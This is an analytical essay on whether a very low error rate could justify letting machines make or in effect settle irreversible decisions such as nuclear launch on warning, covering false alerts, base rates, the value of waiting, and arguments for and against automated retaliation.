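# Irreversible catastrophe and automated decisions: can a low error rate justify them?

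## What an irreversible automated decision is

An irreversible automated decision is one that a machine carries out or settles in practice, and whose main effects nobody can undo or compensate for. A machine settles a decision in practice when people act on its output without an effective check. The subject arose from the case of launching nuclear missiles in response to a computer warning of attack. Weapons that select human targets raise a related problem on a smaller scale. All such machines make mistakes, though some make very few, and people who study them disagree about whether a very low error rate could ever be good enough.

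### Degrees of irreversibility

When a targeting system misidentifies a civilian as a combatant and the civilian dies, the death cannot be reversed. Investigators can still look for the fault, and the army can repair or withdraw the system before it kills again.

A military alert is different, because people can still call it off. Early on 3 June 1980, displays at the US Strategic Air Command in Nebraska showed Soviet missiles on their way. Bomber crews started their engines and a command aircraft took off in Hawaii. The duty officers at three command posts conferred, doubted the warning and cancelled the alert after three minutes and 12 seconds, according to the computer scientist Alan Borning (1987), in *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War*. Unlike missiles, bombers can also turn back once they are in the air, and officials saw early that this difference mattered. A National Security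 Council study from around 1960, a declassified paper published by the National Security Archive (2019), expressed doubt that US doctrine would permit the launch of "irrecallable" missiles solely on information from a warning system.

The physicist Richard Garwin later proposed moving the point of no return to after launch. As Borning describes the scheme, about 50 missiles would launch unarmed after a satellite warning and arm in flight only if they received a coded command. Borning objected that the Soviet Union would see 50 missiles coming and might launch a strike of its own. So a reversible step by one side may still provoke an irreversible response from the other.

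A global catastrophe is more irreversible than either case, because it may leave nobody able to correct the error. Most safety engineering relies on correcting faults after an accident. When an aircraft crashes, investigators find out why, and later aircraft are safer. After a full nuclear exchange, there might be no investigation and no later version of the system.

### How launch on warning works

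Launch on warning means firing nuclear missiles when sensors indicate an attack, before any warhead has landed. Officials often call this "launch under attack." The main alternative is to ride out the attack and retaliate only after confirming that it has happened.

The policy exists because land-based missiles stand in silos at known positions. As missiles became more accurate, American and Soviet planners worried that a first strike could destroy the silos, a weakness that submarines at sea do not share. One remedy was to launch the missiles before the strike landed. In 1970 Harold Brown, later US Secretary of Defense, thought this could deter an attack on the American missile fields by making it "a relatively risky and unattractive" proposition, according to the National Security Archive.

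Nuclear command and control is the name for the people, sensors, computers and communications through which a state authorises, launches or holds back its nuclear weapons. Knight-Boyle (2025), in *All the King's Weapons*, describes how the American version would handle a warning today:

1. Satellites detect the heat of rocket engines almost at once. Ground stations process the data and send it to the aerospace warning command NORAD in Colorado, to Strategic Command in Omaha and to the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon.
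2. Warning teams assess how confident they are that missiles are heading for the United States. If confidence is high, the president could hear of it only minutes after the launch.
3. Ground radars can pick up the missiles in mid-flight, about ten minutes after launch. Radar and infrared sensors rely on different physical principles, so one fault is unlikely to deceive both.
4. Officers and advisers join an emergency conference, where the head of Strategic Command would probably brief the president on strike options that planners have prepared in advance. Only the president can order a launch. He may pick an option, ask for a different one, or wait.
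5. If he gives the order, the Pentagon centre transmits it to the launch crews.

The president may decide before the third step is complete. Knight-Boyle notes that, under time pressure, the president could order a launch before the ground systems have provided any information beyond the satellite report.

A president would have only minutes to choose a response to a nuclear attack, because every step must fit into the same half hour. An intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an organisation that works to reduce nuclear risks, estimates that the American launch process takes two minutes for land-based missiles and twelve for those on submarines. That leaves 28 or 18 minutes to detect the attack, assess it, reach the president, explain the options and choose one. At most twelve of those minutes are available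 for the choice itself. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, estimated roughly six in Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Q&A*, and a separate NTI timeline allows two or three at best. The estimates seem to differ mainly in how much time they set aside for the earlier steps. Missiles fired from submarines near the coast would arrive sooner, which would reduce all of these estimates.

The president may also have to decide without key advisers. Arms Control Today's *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* reports that in exercises and real alerts over the decade or so before 2018, notification often failed to reach them in time, and sometimes only the president and the head of Strategic Command were on the call. At Congress's request, Chambers, Warden and colleagues studied ways to give the president more time.

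### Three roles for a machine

A machine acts when its output triggers a launch with no person in between. During a missile warning, a program would compare the sensor data with a threshold and send the launch order if the data exceeded it. A false alarm would then cause a real attack as fast as the electronics allowed.

A machine recommends when it offers a conclusion or an option that a person can accept or refuse. If the machine cannot proceed without that person's approval, there is a human in the loop. Whether the approval is an effective check depends on the information and time the person has. A president with a few minutes, a computer-processed report of an attack and a short list of prepared strikes has little basis for refusing. Most versions of launch on warning under discussion around 1980 left the president a yes-or-no choice. Schaefer (1981), in *'Launch On Warning'*, judged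 this veto nearly useless because nobody could make a well-informed decision in the time available. Blair (2020), in *Loose Cannons*, argues more broadly that the American posture steers the decision toward existing contingency plans.

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook evidence against it, makes refusal harder still. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, the US lieutenant general Shanahan (2025) expects this bias to be worst in a crisis, when time is short, the situation is ambiguous and stress is extreme. People do sometimes refuse, as the officers did in June 1980 and as a Soviet duty officer did in September 1983, when he judged a satellite alarm false. A recommendation therefore settles the outcome in some conditions and leaves it open in others, and the label "human in the loop" covers both.

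The third role, filtering, is easier to miss. A machine filters when it selects, merges or ranks information before any person sees it. Borning described the growing military use of "data fusion", in which computers combine reports from many sensors into one coherent picture because people can no longer do it by hand fast enough. In the June 1980 alert, officers grew suspicious partly because different command posts were receiving different information and the displays followed no logical pattern. Software that merged those feeds into one consistent display might have removed the clue that revealed the error. A filter can also discard evidence of a real attack. Shanahan's worry about present-day AI is mostly about filtering by intelligence and surveillance software outside the nuclear system, which could shape what leaders believe is happening without their knowing that AI was involved.

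By the definition at the start, a decision is automated whenever the machine acts. It is also automated when the machine recommends or filters and nobody later in the process has the time or the independent information to catch a mistake.

### Two kinds of error

A false positive is an alarm when there is no attack, or an identification when there is no valid target. A false negative is a failure to detect a real attack or a valid target. With a given set of sensors, designers can usually reduce one only by accepting more of the other. If they lower the threshold for an alarm, the system will miss fewer attacks but raise more false alarms.

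Herbert York, a physicist who had been the Pentagon's first Director of Defense Research and Engineering, told a House subcommittee that a missile defence system needed a hair trigger, so that it would fire at the right second after years of standing idle, but also a trigger stiff enough that it would never fire on a false alarm (*York Testifies on ABM*, 1969). He called these requirements contradictory and said they were bound to lower the system's reliability. Offensive missiles did not necessarily face the same conflict, he added, because a missile meant for retaliation does not have to be launched at a precise moment chosen by the attacker. Launch on warning removes that advantage, and less than a year later York argued that it faced the same two requirements.

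The base rate is how often the thing a detector looks for occurs among all the cases it examines. For nuclear missile attacks, it is zero so far. With a base rate this low, two measures that are both called the "error rate" can differ greatly. The share of harmless events that set off an alarm may be tiny, but the share of alarms that are false has been 100 percent, because no alarm of a nuclear missile attack has ever turned out to be true.

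### Where the question comes from

Doubts about launch on warning are nearly as old as the missiles. A witness recalled Robert McNamara, Kennedy's Secretary of Defense, telling a general that the United States would never launch on warning while they both held office, even if that meant building 10,000 missiles so that enough would survive an attack. This account is also in the National Security Archive's collection.

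York brought the criticism to a wide public in *Military Technology and National Security* (1969), an article in Scientific American. Schaefer reports that he thought launch on warning "technically viable" but feared what it would do in response to a false alarm or a small or accidental attack. He also found it "morally and politically unacceptable" that anyone should make such a terrible decision at such short notice. In *Herbert York's statement to Subcommittee on Arms Control, under Senate Foreign Relations* (1970), York argued that the time available, from a few minutes to perhaps 20, was too short for anyone to stop and ask what the signals meant. The decision would therefore have to be made "by a computer, by a pre-programmed President, or by some pre-programmed delegate". Analysts would have written the plan long before, in what York called an "antiseptic and unreal atmosphere".

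Better engineering answers only one of these two objections. A more reliable computer would give fewer false alarms, but the president would still be pre-programmed, formally taking part in a decision that the plan and the time limit had already mostly settled. York also worried about the Soviet side. He argued that American missile developments were pushing Moscow toward launch on warning, and that Americans could not ensure that Soviet computers would recognise a false alarm.

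Computer scientists took up the subject in the 1980s, after the American false alerts of 1979 and 1980 had become public. Borning argued that neither superpower could responsibly adopt weapons and policies that assume computers will work without failure. He said there was considerable doubt whether anyone could achieve adequate reliability, and that the standard had to be higher here than for any other computer system because the disaster would be so great. Garwin considered the same risk and reached the opposite conclusion. Schaefer writes that Garwin accepted that some chance of error would remain even with elaborate safeguards, but thought the gain in deterrence justified it.

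Machine learning has brought the question back. In September 2025, Shanahan saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems or formal decision procedures, but he considered its spread into neighbouring systems "all but certain". Governments have begun to pledge that humans will keep control of nuclear launches, as the American and Chinese presidents did in November 2024. Such a pledge plainly excludes a machine that acts, but its requirements for a machine that recommends or filters are much less clear.

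The German computer scientists Karl Hans Bläsius and Jörg Siekmann argue that no achievable error rate is low enough for decisions of this kind. Testing that claim requires defining the error rate. The most useful definition is the probability that a false positive leads to the irreversible act over a stated period of service. False negatives and the mistakes people would make in the machine's place also matter, but they should be compared with this rate separately, not combined with it into a single accuracy figure. The question is then whether any rate above zero is low enough to justify letting a machine take an irreversible decision or in effect determine it.

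## The argument from irreversibility and the objection that small risks are acceptable

### Bläsius and Siekmann's argument

The shortest version of the case against letting a machine decide comes from Bläsius and Siekmann (2021), in *Unintended nuclear war*. Its steps are:

1. The data behind an alarm are uncertain and incomplete, so no machine can judge every alarm correctly.
2. Once a mistaken counterstrike has begun, nobody can correct it.
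3. Engineers made other technologies safe by trial and error. They cannot do this with a nuclear launch, and can test early warning systems only in simulation.
4. A mistake could kill billions of people and might end human life.
5. A computer therefore may not take the final decision to counterattack.

Bläsius and Siekmann explain their distrust of the data in a longer German article, *KI in militärischen Frühwarnsystemen* (2021). Some of the rules a program reasons with are uncertain because they hold only most of the time. A car's owner, for example, is usually the person using it. Other rules are vague because words like "bright" and "large" have no sharp boundary. The data are also incomplete whenever a sensor misses something, such as a missile built to evade detection. AI researchers have methods for reasoning under all these conditions, but the conclusions are only probable. A program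 can detect a false conclusion only if it contradicts other information.

A more capable program would still work from the same sensor readings, so better AI cannot remove this problem entirely. But this shows only that errors will sometimes happen, which is equally true of lifts and anaesthetics. The argument depends much more on what happens after an error.

Bläsius and Siekmann illustrate trial and error with a serious accident in which a Tesla mistook the tarpaulin on a truck for open road. Engineers then improved the classification software. Parts of an early warning system can be tested in a similar way, because satellites regularly observe ordinary rocket launches and operators can check how the computers classified them. But there are no such records of a large nuclear attack, so an algorithm meant to recognise one would have to learn from simulated data. *Artificial Intelligence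 and the Future of Strategic Stability*, an article in the Texas National Security Review, also points out this risk.

The conclusion about computers does not quite follow, because people make mistakes with the same data. Bläsius and Siekmann accept this in the German article, where they write that neither people nor machines can decide without error in the few minutes available, and that nobody can say in general which would decide better. They conclude more broadly that launching before the enemy's missiles land is untenable whether people, machines or both together decide, because the survival of humanity should not depend on the decision of one person or one machine.

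That wider conclusion relies on the same article's further claim that an attacked state can wait for the warheads to land and still have enough time and weapons for a devastating reply. The argument is much weaker for a state that cannot do this.

Bläsius does not object to automation in general. Marischka (2026) reports in *Wahrscheinlichkeiten dauerhaft größer Null*, a review of Bläsius's recent book on AI and war, that Bläsius hopes self-driving cars will cause far fewer accidents. He also thinks autonomous weapons could become more accurate and kill fewer bystanders. In both cases he is willing to compare error rates and accept the lower one.

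### The value of waiting

Environmental economists reached a related conclusion. Suppose a government can build on a wild valley now for a certain benefit of 10, or wait a year. By then it will know whether the preserved valley is worth 18 or nothing, which are equally likely. Preservation is worth 9 on average, so a planner who ignores the coming information builds at once. A planner who waits will keep the valley if it is worth 18, and will otherwise build a year late for a benefit of, say, 9. Waiting is then worth 13.5 on average, more than the 10 from building now.

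Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and the French economist Claude Henry, in the same year, established the general result for all-or-nothing choices that are permanent and have uncertain future benefits. A planner who ignores the information that may arrive later undervalues waiting and will build too readily. This is called the irreversibility effect. Keeping options open has value when people will learn more later, and an irreversible act destroys that value. Fisher and Hanemann (1986), in *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection*, point out that this value exists even for a decision-maker who is indifferent to risk and cares only about the average outcome.

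Economists later disputed how far the effect extends to choices of degree, such as how much of the valley to build on. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, argued that the real exceptions are few and probably unimportant in practice. One exception, according to *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, occurs when people are very unwilling to trade benefits in one period for benefits in another. This dispute matters little for a missile alarm, because the choice between launching and waiting is all-or-nothing.

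The OECD's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Environment* notes that delay gains nothing if no further information is coming. After a missile alarm, new information arrives sooner and settles the question more completely than in most environmental policy decisions. Ground radar data arrive within minutes, and within roughly half an hour the warheads have either exploded or not.

Waiting can also be irreversible. Fisher and Hanemann studied a polluted lake, where trout may never return if the authorities delay too long, even after the pollution stops. In that case, acting early keeps options open. They compare how useful later information would be after acting and after not acting. For a missile alarm, this comparison usually favours waiting. News that the alarm was false is very useful to a president who has waited, but nearly useless to one who has already launched, because he cannot call the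 missiles back. But if a real attack would destroy all his weapons, a president who waits can use only information that arrives in the minutes before impact.

### When launching beats waiting

A simple calculation shows how much depends on what waiting would cost. Let *p* be the probability that the attack is real, given the alarm and everything else the decision-maker knows. Let *H* be the harm of launching when there is no attack, including the retaliation that would follow. Let *D* be the extra harm of having waited when the attack is real, compared with having launched at once. Launching has the lower expected harm only if

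*p* × *D* > (1 − *p*) × *H*

or, rearranged,

*D* / *H* > (1 − *p*) / *p*

| Probability that the attack is real | Launching is better only if the loss from waiting is more than |
|---|---|
| 1% | 99 times the harm of a mistaken launch |
| 10% | 9 times |
| 50% | 1 times |
| 90% | 1/9 |
| 99.9% | 1/999 |

If the alarm is 1 percent likely to be real, the loss from waiting during a real attack must be more than 99 times as bad as starting a nuclear war by mistake to justify launching. It is hard to think of a loss that large. At 99.9 percent, the required loss falls to about a thousandth of the harm of a mistaken launch. The relevant probability is the chance that an attack is under way given the alarm, which can be much lower than the detector's accuracy because real attacks are so rare.

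The loss from waiting is easy to overestimate. Launching on warning does not stop the incoming warheads, so the people they hit die either way. Waiting loses only the missiles that the attack destroys in their silos and any benefit from using them early, such as hitting enemy weapons not yet fired. Submarines at sea can still retaliate after an attack, so for a state that has them, this loss is much smaller than the harm of the attack as a whole. Suppose a mistaken launch would kill a billion people. Even at 99.9 percent certainty that the attack is real, a prompt launch would have to prevent about a million deaths to offset the risk of a mistake. If the submarines can still retaliate, it is unclear whose deaths a prompt launch would prevent.

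Waiting can be better than launching even if the president is completely certain that missiles are on their way. If the attack consists of one missile, or of a few fired by accident, an immediate full-scale reply turns a limited disaster into a general war. York feared this outcome as well as the false alarm.

Armed forces that can survive a first strike are therefore important both because they deter an attack and because a state that has them loses little by doubting an alarm. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* similarly argues from the study of state behaviour that the more confident a state is that it could still retaliate, the less reason it has to automate in dangerous ways. The article treats this as a theoretical expectation, because there is almost no evidence yet of how states will use AI in nuclear systems.

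It also describes how AI could weaken that confidence. Drones could follow mobile missile launchers on land, and seabed sensors could detect submarines passing through narrow waters such as those between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. Better surveillance would make waiting riskier for the state being watched. Its leaders might feel pressure to launch on warning even if their own warning computers had not changed.

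### Flying, vaccines and reactors

Nobody requires aircraft, vaccines or nuclear reactors to be perfect. Planes occasionally crash and vaccines occasionally cause severe reactions, but many more people would die if we gave them up. Regulators set numerical limits for the risk from reactors. If a very low error rate is good enough for these technologies, anyone who thinks no error rate would be good enough for a computer that assesses missile warnings needs to explain why.

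Irreversibility alone does not explain why some small risks are unacceptable. Every death in a plane crash is irreversible, yet people accept the small risk of flying. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein observes in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (2008) that, because time runs only one way, any loss is irreversible in a sense, even an afternoon spent playing tennis instead of working. A principle that forbade small risks of irreversible loss would forbid nearly everything.

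The size of the loss is a better criterion. A crash may kill several hundred people, but aviation continues. Over millions of flights, a low accident rate produces a fairly predictable toll that society can weigh against the benefits. *Risks of AI-based early warning and decision-making systems in missile defence*, from bidt, a Bavarian research institute for digital technology, makes the same distinction between ordinary weapons, whose errors usually have limited effects, and nuclear weapons, whose errors could endanger the whole human race. It also compares false missile warnings to misdiagnosis by experienced doctors working under time pressure. This comparison fits the errors better than their consequences, because a patient may get a second opinion and medicine continues after a wrong diagnosis.

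A defender of small risks can reply that a large loss still has a finite expected value. A one-in-a-billion chance of killing eight billion people amounts to eight expected deaths, and societies accept activities that kill eight people. The arithmetic is correct, but it leaves out the chance to learn from errors. Aviation reached its low accident rate by learning from crashes, which nobody could do after an error that ended civilisation. The arithmetic also counts only the people killed, although the death of everyone would prevent the lives of all later generations too.

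Treating the loss as infinite, as some people do, does not help much in deciding whether an error rate is acceptable. It would rule out any probability of error above zero, but a real attack could also end civilisation, and so could a failure to deter one. With an infinite loss on both sides of the comparison, the calculation gives no answer. "Unbounded" is more useful as a description of a disaster that leaves no institutions to limit or repair the damage.

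Consent also distinguishes the cases, though less clearly. Passengers choose to fly, patients or their parents usually agree to a vaccine, and in both cases the person who takes the risk gets most of the benefit. A nuclear war would kill people in countries that had no part in the dispute and no vote on anyone's launch policy. Lack of consent is a good reason to demand more safety, but not perfect safety, because governments impose some risks on people who never agreed to them. Residents near a reactor may have opposed its construction, and a government that refuses to launch on warning also takes a risk on its citizens' behalf.

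Nuclear reactors are the most awkward example for the argument from irreversibility, because many countries accept their risks even though a severe accident can make land uninhabitable for generations and harm people who wanted nothing to do with nuclear power. The main difference between a reactor accident and an automated nuclear launch is that other reactors, regions and governments survive the accident.

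Refusing to act also harms people. An air defence system that never fires will eventually let a real missile through, and a health service that waits for a perfectly safe vaccine will leave people to die of the disease. This objection is strong where the machine's action protects someone. It is much weaker for launch on warning, because the missiles a state fires in retaliation do not protect its cities.

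Bläsius offers a more mathematical reason for rejecting small risks. Marischka quotes him as writing that an event whose probability stays permanently above zero is certain to happen, and only the date is open. This is true if the yearly probability stays above some fixed level above zero, however low, but not if it falls fast enough. A risk that began at 1 percent a year and halved every year would never reach zero, but the chance that the event ever happened would remain below 2 percent. The argument is also too broad, since it applies equally to plane crashes and, if a deliberate nuclear attack always has some probability, to that as well. Judging a risk requires knowing how large it is, how long it lasts and whether people can reduce it.

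### Human error as the standard

A more serious objection is that the argument compares machines with a perfect decision-maker, when the alternative is an officer or president who may be tired or frightened. Suppose that people would wrongly launch nuclear weapons after one false alarm in 10,000, and a machine after one in 100,000. Insisting on a human decision as a matter of principle would then mean accepting ten times the expected harm from false alarms.

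Automation could prevent some catastrophic errors. Messmer (2025), in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, argues that AI in early warning systems could help prevent nuclear escalation, provided people understand the risks better. Bläsius and Siekmann think a machine might have avoided the error in 2020 when an Iranian crew, expecting an American attack, shot down an airliner. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* describes a typical pattern in which people first overrate a new technology, then underrate it after it has become more reliable than they believe. Refusing to use the technology during that later period would cause avoidable errors.

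It is less clear how much AI would add. According to an article in War on the Rocks, the American system already combines satellite and radar data so well that AI might bring only incremental gains in speed and quality.

Comparing average error rates also hides whether errors occur together. Imagine that three officers must all approve a launch, and that each has a one in ten chance of believing a false alarm. If they judge independently, all three will be wrong one time in 1,000. Three copies of a program with the same error rate will all give the same answer when they receive the same data, so they will all be wrong one time in ten. A state that installed the same software at every command post would lose the protection that three different people can provide.

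The contrast between people and software is less sharp in practice. Officers who have the same training and look at the same screens are far from independent, and engineers can build separate programs that use different sensors. A repeatable software error is also easier to find and fix than a mistake someone makes on a bad night, though it has to be found before it causes harm. Bläsius and Siekmann note that a human decision may depend on who is on duty and how that person feels. The risk that software will copy its errors is therefore a reason to require several different checks, some of which could be automated.

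Another reply is that people understand the political context. In October 1960, operators in the American warning system dismissed a report of incoming missiles partly because the Soviet leader was visiting New York. Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet duty officer who dismissed the satellite alarm of September 1983, doubted that the United States would begin a war with only five missiles. Bläsius and Siekmann suggest in the English article that an AI system would have been more likely to believe that alarm and would have started the counterattack, but in the German article they say only that a machine might have done so. The more cautious wording is better, because a programmer could easily have included a rule that five missiles are an implausible first strike.

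Context can also mislead. In a crisis, people look for connections between events, and Bläsius and Siekmann warn that an unrelated incident that coincides with a false alarm could make the alarm seem plausible. Giving the machine political information does not solve this, because that information is vague and incomplete. They mention Preview, a German military project begun in 2018 to predict crises and wars from sources that include market prices, crime rates and social media. They found no sign of a link to missile warning. But if officials assessing an alarm also saw a program's prediction of war, they might conclude that the alarm was real. Human knowledge of context is therefore most useful when relations are calm, and may do harm in a crisis, when a false alarm is most dangerous.

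None of these replies fully defeats the objection. If a machine made fewer false alarms than a person, and its errors were no more dangerous, the person would have no special claim to decide. But the machine need not replace the person. If both must agree that an attack is real before a launch, a false launch requires both to be wrong. The risk of a false launch is then no higher than it would be with the more reliable of the two alone, as long as the person does not become careless because the machine is there. This arrangement will miss more real attacks, but a state that can safely wait can tolerate that. A machine's greater reliability is therefore a much stronger reason to let it stop a launch than to let it start one.

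### Automated retaliation as a deterrent

The comparison so far has assumed that an attack or a false alarm occurs, but supporters of automation argue that a machine could prevent the attack. Reader Supported News' *Never Give Artificial Intelligence the Nuclear Codes* describes a proposal by the American defence analysts Curtis McGiffin and Adam Lowther for an AI system that could make the launch decision itself if necessary. They fear that new weapons have left the president so little time to order a reply that an enemy might hope to strike first and escape retaliation.

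Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, give a more general theory of why this might work. A threat to use nuclear weapons against another nuclear power is hard to believe because carrying it out would invite the destruction of the state that made it, so its leaders would have strong reason to back down. An automated system does not take this danger into account unless it is programmed to. By switching one on, leaders give up some of their ability to back down, which political scientists call tying one's hands, and this makes the threat more believable.

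The idea goes back to the economist Thomas Schelling, who imagined two mountaineers roped together. One cannot credibly threaten to jump, since he would die too. But he can move closer to the edge, where either might slip, and the other may give in to avoid an accident. In this kind of bargaining, an automated system exerts pressure partly through its risk of error, so an engineer who removed that risk would weaken the threat. Schwartz and Horowitz found some support for this effect on credibility in survey experiments, but they say their findings do not mean states should adopt such systems.

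A deliberate attack and a mistaken launch could each lead to a full nuclear exchange, so suppose the harm is about the same. Automation then reduces expected harm only if it lowers the yearly chance of a deliberate attack by more than the yearly chance that the machine starts a war. If the chance of an attack without automation were one in 1,000 a year, even a machine that deterred every attack would have to launch by mistake less than once in 1,000 years on average. If it deterred only a tenth of the attacks, the limit would be once in 10,000 years. Nobody knows these numbers, but when the chance of attack is already low, the chance of a mistaken launch must be even lower for automation to reduce expected harm.

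Automation adds even less to deterrence when a state's forces can survive an attack, because an enemy who expects submarines to retaliate has little to gain by attacking, with or without an automated launch. It adds most for states whose weapons are vulnerable, and those states would also be under the most pressure to accept a dangerous machine. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* emphasises that leaders generally want to keep control over escalation, which gives them another reason to be reluctant. Being unable to back down makes a threat credible, but it would also have prevented the American officers from cancelling their alert in June 1980.

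The Soviet system known as Perimeter, or Dead Hand, shows that automated retaliation need not mean launching on warning. As Schwartz and Horowitz describe it, the system, once switched on, used radiation, seismic and air pressure sensors to look for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it found them and then could not communicate with the leadership, it passed the authority to launch to an officer in a protected bunker. Accounts differ on how the system worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it. Marischka's review repeats a claim that it could launch without any human control.

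On the more common account, the design had one important advantage over launch on warning. It responded to explosions that had already happened, so a false satellite alarm alone would not have triggered it. Soviet leaders who trusted it could have waited out an alarm, knowing that retaliation would follow even if they died. An accidental explosion combined with a communications failure might still have given an isolated officer the power to start a war. But an argument against automation that shortens the time for a decision does not automatically apply to automation that makes it safer to wait.

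### Precaution and its critics

The precautionary principle seems well suited to cases like this. Its strong form calls for regulation even without proof that serious harm is likely, and it requires the people who create a possible risk to prove safety, which the makers of a launch computer could not do.

Every alternative to automated launch also carries some risk. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2003) calls the strong form of the principle "literally paralyzing", because action, inaction and everything in between all carry some risk. Waiting out an alarm risks losing missiles in their silos, and human control risks human error. Bläsius and Siekmann wrote their English article to honour the UN treaty that bans nuclear weapons. Giving up the weapons would remove the risk of launching them by mistake, but it might leave a state exposed to an opponent that cheated. A demand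 for zero risk cannot help anyone choose among these options, because none of them satisfies it.

Sunstein accepts some forms of precaution, and in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) he proposes two narrower principles. When a harm is irreversible and regulators do not know how large or likely it is, they should pay something to keep the ability to prevent it later. This rule is based on what economists call the irreversibility effect. When a catastrophe is possible, regulators should take special precautions against the worst case, partly because people tend to underestimate the expected losses from catastrophes. Both principles let governments weigh costs and do not require them to eliminate risk.

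The principle for irreversible harm sometimes favours action. Sunstein notes that people who worry about irreversibility in climate change usually want to "act, then learn", because greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for a long time. After a missile alarm, the same concern favours learning first, because a launch cannot be undone. In both cases, the cautious choice leaves more options for later.

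Sunstein describes another meaning of irreversibility, from environmental ethics, in which some losses, such as the extinction of a species, are different in kind from losses that money can make good. People who object to letting a machine decide on nuclear war often seem to have something like this in mind, and York's complaint about a "pre-programmed President" may belong here too. A more accurate machine would not answer this objection. But the objection does not settle the policy either, since Sunstein says that treating a loss as different in kind does not determine which policy to choose. It does not make what is lost infinitely valuable, and people already spend limited sums to reduce the risk of losing things they consider irreplaceable.

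### A ban, a high bar or a duty to keep waiting possible

The fact that machines make mistakes does not by itself justify an absolute ban on their use. When launching is compared with waiting, a launch can be justified if the attack is almost certainly real and waiting would do enough harm. A rule that excluded every chance of error would also exclude human decisions. A ban is still sensible in practice if nobody can show in advance that a machine meets the required standard, much as regulators keep an unproven drug off the market. But that justification depends on the evidence. A ban meant to last whatever the evidence shows needs a different argument, such as the view that only a human can legitimately take responsibility for such a decision.

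A very high bar is easier to defend, and how high it is should depend on how much harm an error could cause. For a launch on warning, the decision-maker would have to be nearly certain of the attack and have good reason to think that waiting would be much worse. Making fewer errors than the average officer would not be enough if the same software could fail everywhere at once. For a weapon that might kill one wrong person, the loss is terrible but limited, and a lower rate of wrongful deaths than human soldiers cause is a serious argument for using it. Bläsius's openness to more accurate autonomous weapons is consistent with this.

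The duty to keep waiting possible is the most secure version of the argument, because it does not depend on anyone's estimate of an error rate. A state can fulfil it with submarines, mobile missiles, communications that survive an attack, and plans that do not require a launch before the first explosion. These make it less dangerous to treat an alarm as false, whether the mistake would have come from a sensor, a program or a president. The Irregular Warfare Center reports that arms control scholars drew a similar lesson from Petrov's decision, which was to protect the time between an alert and the response. It adds that military AI is developing in the opposite direction, with systems designed to shorten that time.

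Some states are less able than others to preserve the option of waiting. Missile submarines are expensive, and a country with a few missiles at known sites may lose all of them in a first strike. Better surveillance could eventually make larger arsenals equally vulnerable. A government in that situation risks losing its missiles if it waits, so it has to fall back on the high bar. It would need to know how likely an alarm is to be real before it could say whether any machine or person had met that bar.

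## How small error rates add up

The probability that an alarm is real depends on how often attacks happen, what share of them the system detects, and how often it raises an alarm when there is no attack. A single "error rate" for a warning system leaves out at least one of these.

### Why most alarms about a rare event are false

Suppose a warning system divides time into intervals and reports after each one whether an attack has begun. One interval in 100,000 contains an attack. The system detects 99 percent of attacks and raises a false alarm in 0.1 percent of intervals without an attack.

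Over 100 million intervals there will be 1,000 attacks, and the system will detect 990 of them. In the other 99,999,000 intervals, it will raise about 99,999 false alarms. Only 990 of its 100,989 alarms, just under 1 percent, are real.

Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the same answer for any set of numbers. It is easiest to use with odds:

odds of an attack after the alarm = odds before the alarm × (share of attacks that set off an alarm ÷ share of quiet intervals that do)

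In the example, the odds of an attack before the alarm are 1 to 99,999. The alarm multiplies them by 0.99 ÷ 0.001, or 990, to about 1 to 101. The alarm is strong evidence, but an attack was so unlikely beforehand that it remains unlikely. If one object in ten were hostile, 99 percent of the alarms from a detector with the same error rates would be correct. An accuracy figure from a setting where targets are common is therefore weak evidence of how a machine would perform as a missile warning system.

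If one quiet interval in 1,000 produces a false alarm, an alarm has about a 1 percent chance of being true, and the earlier comparison of launching and waiting strongly favours waiting. Engineers would have to cut false alarms to about one quiet interval in 100,000 to make an alarm as likely to be true as false, and to one in 10 million to make it 99 percent certain.

The length of the interval matters too. A false alarm rate of 0.1 percent produces one false alarm in just under three years if the system reports daily, but more than 500 a year if it reports every minute. The interval also changes how often attacks occur under an assumed base rate of one in 100,000, from every 274 years with daily intervals to every ten weeks with one-minute intervals. If attacks come every 274 years and the system reports every minute, only about one alarm in 145,000 is real.

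The base rate in this example is invented, and a real one would change with events. If a war were under way and officials put the chance of an attack in the next interval at one in 1,000, the same alarm would be about 50 percent likely to be real. They would be right to take it more seriously than in peacetime, but the higher figure comes almost entirely from their estimate of the danger. If fear has led them to overestimate that danger by a factor of 100, the true chance that the alarm is real is still about 1 percent.

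### A small risk taken thousands of times

After the American false alerts of 1979 and 1980, the Senate Armed Services Committee asked two of its members, Hart and Goldwater, to investigate. Their report, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), described how often the system produced signals that officers had to assess. Satellites compared the heat they detected with the recorded heat signatures of Soviet missiles, but other sources in the atmosphere and on the ground could look similar.

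The duty officers at four command posts held a missile display conference when an indication needed assessment, or when operators moved or adjusted a sensor in a way that might produce odd readings. If the commander of NORAD saw a possible threat, more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, joined a threat assessment conference and could start moving forces out of danger. The last stage was a missile attack conference with the president.

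Hart and Goldwater counted 3,703 routine missile display conferences from January 1979 to June 1980, or about 2,470 a year. Officers held another 147 to evaluate possible threats to North America. Four events led to a threat assessment conference, and none led to a missile attack conference.

NORAD did not count all 3,703 events as false alarms. At a hearing in the Ninth Circuit's *Johnson vs. Weinberger* (1985), however, a lawyer challenging launch on warning cited the senators' report as evidence of "thousands of false alerts" a year. Marsh (1985), in *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War*, a thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, reserves the term "false alarm" for a mistaken display of missiles heading for territory that the United States defends. Even the four more serious events do not fit one description. In March 1980, the sensors correctly detected four Soviet missiles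 that a submarine force had fired in training, and the mistake was about where one of them might be going.

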